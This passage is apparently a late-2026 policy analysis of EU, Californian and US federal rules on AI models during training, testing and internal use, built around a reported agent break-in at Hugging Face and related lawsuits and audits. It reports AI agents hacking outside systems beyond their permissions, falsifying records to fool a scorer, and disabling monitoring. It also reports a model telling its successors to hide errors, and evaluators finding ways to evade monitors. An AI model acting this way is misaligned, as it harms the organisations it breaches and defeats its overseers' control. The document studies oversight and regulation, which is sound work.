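The Code's security rules require signatories to protect against insider threats, including a model that steals its own weights or sabotages the company's work. An AI agent resembles a human insider because it already has legitimate access to systems behind the company's outer defences. The required measures include sandboxes, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution, and checks for signs of tampering with the training data. These measures apply until the developer deletes or publishes the weights, so an unused checkpoint in storage needs protection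 too.

These measures are mostly meant to keep model weights inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 never moved their own weights, although a better sandbox would have stopped them too. The Code mentions monitoring as a possible safety measure but does not specifically require live monitoring of training runs.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act applies once a company places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. It does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. Product law normally works this way because its purpose is to protect the people who buy or encounter a product. Lawmakers also did not want to burden laboratories whose work might never be released.

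The Act nevertheless requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development. The Commission tried to reconcile the two rules in its July 2025 guidelines. It considers that a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and that any later development by the same company is part of the same model. Once a company sells a model, its duties therefore also cover how it trained that model.

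If a company trains a base model, sells one version of it and keeps another for research, both versions may count as the same model under the guidelines, and the Act may cover the research version. If the company trains a separate base model and never sells any version of it, the Act probably does not apply to that model.

The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in could belong to either case, since it is unclear whether it shared a pretraining run with a released model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, had already been released, so it is easier to argue that the Act covered it.

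OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release but hopes to train later products from the same base model. If it does, its duties under the Act will probably cover the training it is doing now. If it abandons the base model, it can argue that the model never came under the Act. OpenAI may not know which will happen until long after the riskiest training is over.

The Act's coverage of internal use is also uncertain. According to a recital (an introductory passage that guides how courts read the law), the Act should not treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator might argue that a model which writes much of the code for a company's next product is essential to that product. The developer could reply that its engineers would have built the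 product anyway, only more slowly. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, so this one would be a weak basis for regulating the models that AI companies use to do their own research.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

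The Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These evaluations can use the developer's programming interface or the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw it. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

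These powers are substantial when a company wants to sell in Europe. They are less useful against a model the company has no plans to sell, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. The Commission could still ask about such a model if the company's security or staff practices also affected its commercial models.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the Commission. The Code gives them five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model exfiltrating its own weights. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. A signatory could therefore have to report such a breach even if nobody was hurt, provided the model was within the Act's scope.

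### What California requires before release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, depends less on release. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, but it also counts computing operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

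A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. The definition of a frontier model is less clear, because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than the limit. If pretraining used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning another 3 × 10²⁵, the model would pass the limit two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. On a strict reading, an incident before that point would not involve a frontier model.

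The law is built around catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
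- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk may come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so California lawmakers clearly intended to include harm before release. OpenAI adopted much of this definition in the compliance document it published in May 2026. The single-incident condition, however, excludes harm that accumulates. A thousand break-ins costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would be a catastrophe under the law. A small break-in could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk if it showed that the same model could carry out a much larger one.

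A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer will set thresholds, apply safeguards, protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and respond to serious incidents. The developer must review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight.

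The law does not specify how good any of these safeguards must be. A company may choose a weak standard, but if it publishes a strict one, it can be punished for failing to meet it. This gives companies a reason to publish vague standards. xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty from its framework within six months of the law taking effect, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

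The first public dispute about this duty came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it was in compliance and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, as the allegation shows, but what that duty requires depends heavily on how the promise is worded. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

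Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a research prototype that goes only to outside testers needs no public report, even if it is dangerous.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The office must limit access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials can therefore learn about a model unknown to the public, but outsiders cannot check what the developer told the office.

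SB 53 also does not define "internal use". Everyday work by employees obviously counts, but a training run or a hacking test may not. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, which suggests that lawmakers saw them as different activities. A developer could therefore argue that the quarterly summaries need not cover risks from training and testing. The state could reply that tens of thousands of agents attacking practice targets are plainly in use.

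### Incidents that developers must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start at discovery, so a company with poor monitoring could report months after the event and still be on time. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its 2026 break-ins about three months after it happened.

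SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

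Only the last of these can apply to a failure that has not yet hurt anyone or caused enormous damage. The table below applies the definitions to events that could happen during training, testing or internal use, assuming the model has passed the compute threshold.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company during a hacking test, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | The damage is far below $1 billion |
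| A thief steals the weights of an unreleased model | Not for the theft alone | The theft must lead to death or injury |
| A model copies itself to an outside server during training | Only if somebody is hurt, or if it deceived its developer and materially raised the catastrophic risk | The law has no separate category for escape |
| A model used by staff secretly disables its monitoring | Possibly | This is deception outside a test, but it must also raise the catastrophic risk |
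| A model deceives its overseers in a test meant to provoke deception | No | The law excludes such tests |
| An agent in a training run disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured | Yes, if this counts as loss of control | The law does not define loss of control |

The Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the definitions, like the first event in the table. Some agents falsified records, but only to fool an automated scorer. California would have to argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's controls and that fooling it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The first claim is plausible, since a developer uses scores to steer a model's training, but the second would be harder to prove.

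The same reasoning applies to most of the incidents at Anthropic. The tests at the UK AI Security Institute differ slightly because the institute is not a developer. But the reporting duty covers any incident involving a developer's models, whoever was running them, so Anthropic would have had to report Mythos 5's behaviour in those tests if it had met one of the definitions.

A separate part of SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. In FindLaw's copy of the law, this part defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, including tampering with or theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. An employee may therefore have grounds to raise an incident that the company does not have to report.

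In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to cover monitoring during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such an amendment would address the period when the July agents were active. It would also impose on OpenAI's rivals a burden that OpenAI had already accepted, though this is no reason to reject it.

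The California Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the state should update its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This review could settle whether a partly trained model counts as a frontier model. The department does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes more of the events of 2026 than the other two do.

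Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, notes that several other states have adopted bills similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could ask better questions about internal models than an agency that mainly handles emergencies, but the shorter deadline won't help with events that the definitions exclude. Illinois also has a law on frontier models, SB 315.

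### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over how it had developed and tested its models. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes in its title, California's Unfair Competition Law and a law that allows the state to act against a public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53.

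The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other people's systems without permission.

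The alleged conduct resembles a breach of two duties in SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its published framework and not to make materially false statements about it. California could still rely on SB 53 through the older law, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. But the older law has an advantage for the state because it does not require a catastrophe and covers misleading statements about safety whether or not they appear in a framework.

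In its nuisance claim, California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Tests of hacking ability have social value, so the state's argument is strongest where OpenAI could have run the same test more safely, for instance by monitoring the agents. OpenAI has since started monitoring such tests, so it would be difficult for the company to argue that monitoring was impracticable.

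The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account partly supports this, because it shows that the company missed several earlier warnings. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that the company had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI's general warnings show that it knew about the danger, but not that it expected this particular test to fail.

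California also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the cases, it is hard to judge how serious they were, because "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to one taking over a server.

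The complaint alleges that, in other incidents, agents attacked or entered code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and that in June they accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. It also alleges that agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, an incident OpenAI had already disclosed.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports Bonta's allegation that agents used internally at OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which he says the company disclosed in October. This is closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face attack is, because it concerns the developer's own monitoring outside a test. To qualify, it would still have to involve deception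 and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) dates the investigative subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK refers to one in October. Both may be right, since the complaint mentions more than one subpoena.

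OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

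Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. But a company can endanger the public even if its competitors do the same, and their incidents have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards were misleading. OpenAI's later improvements are more relevant, because a court has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. The September incident weakens this defence, since an agent got past the network restrictions after OpenAI had announced its new controls.

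California wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful practices. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. For 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would pay $200,000. The total would be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person who received a misleading statement. The court order could still matter far more than the penalty, because it could require safeguards during training and testing that SB 53 leaves to the company.

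No court has yet ruled on any of these claims. If California wins, OpenAI and other developers will have a stronger legal reason to contain and monitor unreleased models. They may also become more reluctant to disclose incidents voluntarily, since much of the state's case appears to come from OpenAI's own disclosures. A clear legal duty to report serious containment failures, whether or not anyone was hurt, would make it harder for companies to withhold them.

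## Federal guidance, outside assessors and proposed legislation in the United States

The US federal government has mostly asked, rather than required, AI developers to control their unreleased models. In autumn 2026 it issued voluntary guidance on training and testing and signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both have called for binding federal law.

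### What the agencies count as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term doesn't mean that the models are more intelligent than people.

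The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to a CISA quote in The Vanguard USA, the agency particularly had in mind "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". That description fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and they either define the task or keep people in charge of it. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

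This definition is much broader than California's list of reportable incidents, most of which require an injury or enormous damage. The Hugging Face attack is clearly a control incident. A model copying itself to an outside server during training is also one, even if staff delete the copy within minutes. The definition probably covers Anthropic's break-ins too, because the agencies' examples include exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error", although Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure.

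"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. Suppose an agent in a training run reads a web page where someone has hidden a command to send its files to an outside address, and it obeys. The agencies would treat that as an instructed action, so the leak would not primarily be a control incident. Distinguishing a model's own departures from its task from outside manipulation helps anyone investigating why a model misbehaved. The distinction is less useful for protecting the files, because a developer needs much the same containment in either case.

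### The ten practices

The agencies arranged the ten practices in five stages and tied them to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten.

| Stage | Practices | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access a task needs; allow network connections only to approved addresses; hold drills |
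| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. protection of the monitors | Watch the model, the software around it, the computer and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. mitigation and shutdown | Preserve weights and checkpoints; pause similar agents; cancel any credentials an agent obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before agents restart | Rebuild from clean copies; replay the incident against the new controls |
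| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. government; 10. the public | Share timelines and transcripts with victims; report near-misses voluntarily |

Much of the guidance is ordinary computer security, but some of it is specific to AI agents. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In particular, they tell developers to restrict copying model weights and running a model where nobody monitors it. Either could let an agent keep running after staff thought they had stopped it.

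They also advise developers to check the key facts of an incident with people and with models from a different family than the model involved. A related model might share the fault under investigation or tend to overlook it.

If an incident happens during training, developers should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. The agencies leave the method to the developer. Anthropic had already faced this problem in August, when it modified its classifier so that training would not reward evasion.

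Under the practice that bears most directly on a company's decisions, the organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. One assessment can cover several runs. After an incident, the organisation should also record its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

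In July, OpenAI resumed testing after an outage without understanding what its agents had been doing. Under the federal practice, a senior person would have had to accept the risk of restarting, and might have asked why the service had failed. But the agencies do not define an acceptable level of risk, so a chief executive who knowingly accepts a high risk has followed the practice, and a chief executive usually wants the run to finish. OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter because they would give each of several managers a veto. An assessment that covers many runs can also go out of date, for example if the agents in one run get a new tool.

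National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer has acted reasonably, even though the agencies wrote that the practices are not legal guidance. A court might consult them in a future case like California's against OpenAI. They would be a poor standard for the July attack, since the agencies published them three months later.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the agencies for writing for laboratories and neglecting the organisations that agents attack. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party, and the victims often learned of them late. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents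 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May.

The agencies recommend that developers set up a channel for reports from affected organisations and notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. But victims still depend on the developer to notice the incident and follow voluntary advice. The objection is strongest as an argument for a legal duty to notify, since better guidance would still be voluntary.

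NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in a NIST workshop in May had warned that agent failures might unfold faster than people can respond.

### Why outside checks matter more before release

Before a company releases a model, the public has only the company's own account of it. The company chooses the tests, judges the results and decides what to publish, and even an honest company can miss something. After release, customers, academics and rivals can all test the model, and they often find faults that the developer missed or played down. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave protection against "blind spots" as a reason for outside assessment, eight months before the Hugging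 Face attack.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in a trial of outside access, to study its monitoring of agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let them take the devices it issued out of the building. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

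An outsider testing a released model would have had little chance of finding the monitoring flaw, because it was in the company's internal system. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The terms of publication were less satisfactory. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers could not tell how much was missing or how important it was. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

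### The White House Accord and OpenAI's agreements

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that broke its commitment by giving its auditor very little access would therefore not be breaking the law.

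On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to non-public models, data and staff. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way of keeping its promise under the accord, in which, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company, it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

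| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope |
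| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; the two intend a further eight weeks or so in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

The four mostly examine models during training and internal use, where the public has no evidence of its own. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and records of the model's actions and monitoring from the run, which may show failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But the assessment covers only one run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

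Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If those tests are poor, good results would have given OpenAI false confidence at every review that relied on them. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

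### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

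One report covers the first claim, and the second will cover the other three. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can check the claims by querying intermediate checkpoints and examining relevant code, training data, and reinforcement learning records, including the rewards and available reasoning. Training deserves particular attention because OpenAI earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

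The strength of the claims about tests and internal use depends largely on the claim about detectability. Suppose a model attempted subversion five times during the period Apollo examines, and each attempt had an independent chance of being noticed. If monitors catch half of all attempts, the chance of missing all five is about 3 per cent. If they catch one in ten, it is about 59 per cent. A clean record is therefore strong evidence in the first case but rather weak in the second.

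Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations in each report, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer. Transluce's terms seem more restrictive, since Mowshowitz reports that it will not be able to publish results about internal-only models.

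Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it, subject to the rules on confidential information. If Apollo can't access the logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it works badly when records are incomplete, which is when an employee's account would be most valuable.

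### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to raise a concern without telling the company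 would be unlikely to use that route.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors well chosen, but his more basic objection is that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could conclude that a monitor works well without asking whether staff switched it on for every run that required it. Compliance is a particularly relevant question for OpenAI because its requirements for training and testing are mostly in posts that no regulator supervises.

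Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers who he says had recently been fired by OpenAI. They regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's promise.

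OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and that a process exists for obtaining statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

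Both descriptions can be accurate. Assessors who can query unreleased checkpoints and read training data know far more than any outsider did a year ago, but they are not as free as an employee to follow an unexpected lead. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could take its secrets to a competitor. That risk is a good reason for cooling-off periods and for devices that stay in the building, but a weaker reason for choosing which employees an assessor may speak to, since those people already work for OpenAI and the agreement already binds the assessor.

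Anthropic made its commitment first, without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei writes that it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's November study of Anthropic's research pace gives some idea of what outsiders can do there, because its estimate puts pressure on one of Anthropic's own thresholds. None of OpenAI's November assessments addresses such an awkward question, although the company may not like what Apollo or METR finds. Anthropic removed parts of the report before publication, so it too limits what the public learns. The study does not show whether evaluators at Anthropic can approach any employee or read internal messages, and an outside evaluator would need to do both to have access like an employee's.

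### Amodei's five principles

Companies can end voluntary access whenever they choose. In his first essay on pacing AI, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace of AI by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. At the end of November he outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

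In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei wants to prevent the full version, in which people no longer play a meaningful part. One reported speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic reportedly waits 14 days.

If a developer produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave 106 days in which the newest model could work on its successor, while a 90-day wait would leave 30. Older models could still help during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop. Testers would also have two or three months to examine each model instead of two weeks.

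Such a rule would apply whether or not the developer released the model. It would be hard to enforce from outside, because an engineer who asks a new model to fix a few lines of training code has arguably broken the rule, and nobody outside the company would know. This may be why the proposal needs embedded evaluators as well as a speed limit. Lawmakers would also have to define "new model", or a company could call each one an update.

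### OpenAI's thresholds and industry standards

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability level, instead of waiting a fixed time. OpenAI has since released data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which would help outsiders judge whether perplexity could be used to mark the levels.

A fixed wait is easy to verify, since anyone with access to the records can count 90 days, but it expires even if testers have found a serious fault that nobody has fixed. A threshold prevents the developer from proceeding until it has made its case, but somebody has to judge what counts as proof. The two would work well together if the developer had to complete the wait and also meet the threshold before proceeding. If companies judged their own proof, however, the threshold would add little to what OpenAI's Preparedness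 Framework already requires.

OpenAI had set out its broader position on federal law in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. He wrote that developers should put a safety standard first if they could not meet it without slowing the growth of capabilities.

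He also proposed a duty that would address the complaint about victims. A developer would have to send another organisation prompt written notice if, during development or testing, a model got past that organisation's security without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data there. The duty would apply even if no one was injured. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and an 84-day delay might have been illegal, depending on how lawmakers defined "prompt".

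Lehane also wants the frontier laboratories to voluntarily write standards together, possibly outside government, beginning with monitoring. An industry standards body could move faster than Congress and would have people who understand the technology, but it could also settle on whatever its least careful member would accept. Lehane rightly insists that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. If the standards arrive years before the rules, however, companies may use them to argue that no law is necessary.

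### Bills in Congress

Congress has made little visible progress towards a law of this kind. In September, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. None appears to have become law by early December, so state laws remain the main binding American rules written for frontier developers.

According to The Vanguard USA, a narrower Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. But "security incident" ordinarily means an attack on the company's own systems, and in most of the 2026 cases the company's model carried out the attack. Congress could use the definition in the federal practices, which covers those cases.

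## How requirements on training and testing differ from those on released systems

The rules with legal force mostly concern a model's release. After the incidents of 2026, developers themselves wrote most of the rules for training and testing, and the federal guidance on those stages is voluntary. The safeguards also differ, since a developer tries to isolate the model from the outside world during training but has to rely on the model to behave well there after release.

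### The four stages compared

The table covers the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic that add to their frameworks, and the main legal duties. "Training" here mostly means reinforcement learning, because a model in pretraining has no tools. "Silent" means the framework has no specific rule on that point at that stage. The alignment row is based on OpenAI's description of its own practice.

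| | Training | Evaluation | Internal deployment | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the requirement | OpenAI: tool use by a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic: its threshold for automated research, with conditions about rivals. Google: a critical capability level (protection of weights only). Meta: a Critical rating. xAI: its own judgement of the risk | OpenAI: as in training. Anthropic: a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Meta: a Critical rating. xAI: its own judgement. Silent: Google | OpenAI: the move from research to staff use. Anthropic: risks well beyond those already reported. Google: high-risk use at either research level. Meta: a High or Critical rating. xAI: its own judgement | A planned release; sale in the EU; deployment under Californian law |
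| Network access | OpenAI: no live internet for frontier models. Anthropic: limits on some kinds of access. Silent: Google, Meta, xAI | OpenAI: sandboxes. Anthropic: none by default in partners' tests. xAI: a sandbox of no set standard. Silent: Google, Meta | OpenAI: internet, Slack and company code, if staff allow it. Anthropic: sandboxes or automatic checks for the most autonomous agents. Silent: Google, Meta, xAI | Whatever customers connect, within the product's controls |
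| Reliance on alignment | Low | Lowest, since refusals are often off | High | High, alongside filters and account checks |
| Monitoring coverage | OpenAI: all frontier runs with tools. Anthropic: a classifier, coverage unstated. Silent: Google, Meta, xAI | OpenAI: all frontier tests with tools. Anthropic: live, by itself or its partner. Silent: Google, Meta, xAI | OpenAI: all use with tools. Anthropic: coding agents, in retrospect. Google: only if the remaining risk calls for it. Silent on coverage: Meta, xAI | OpenAI: most settings, plus account monitoring |
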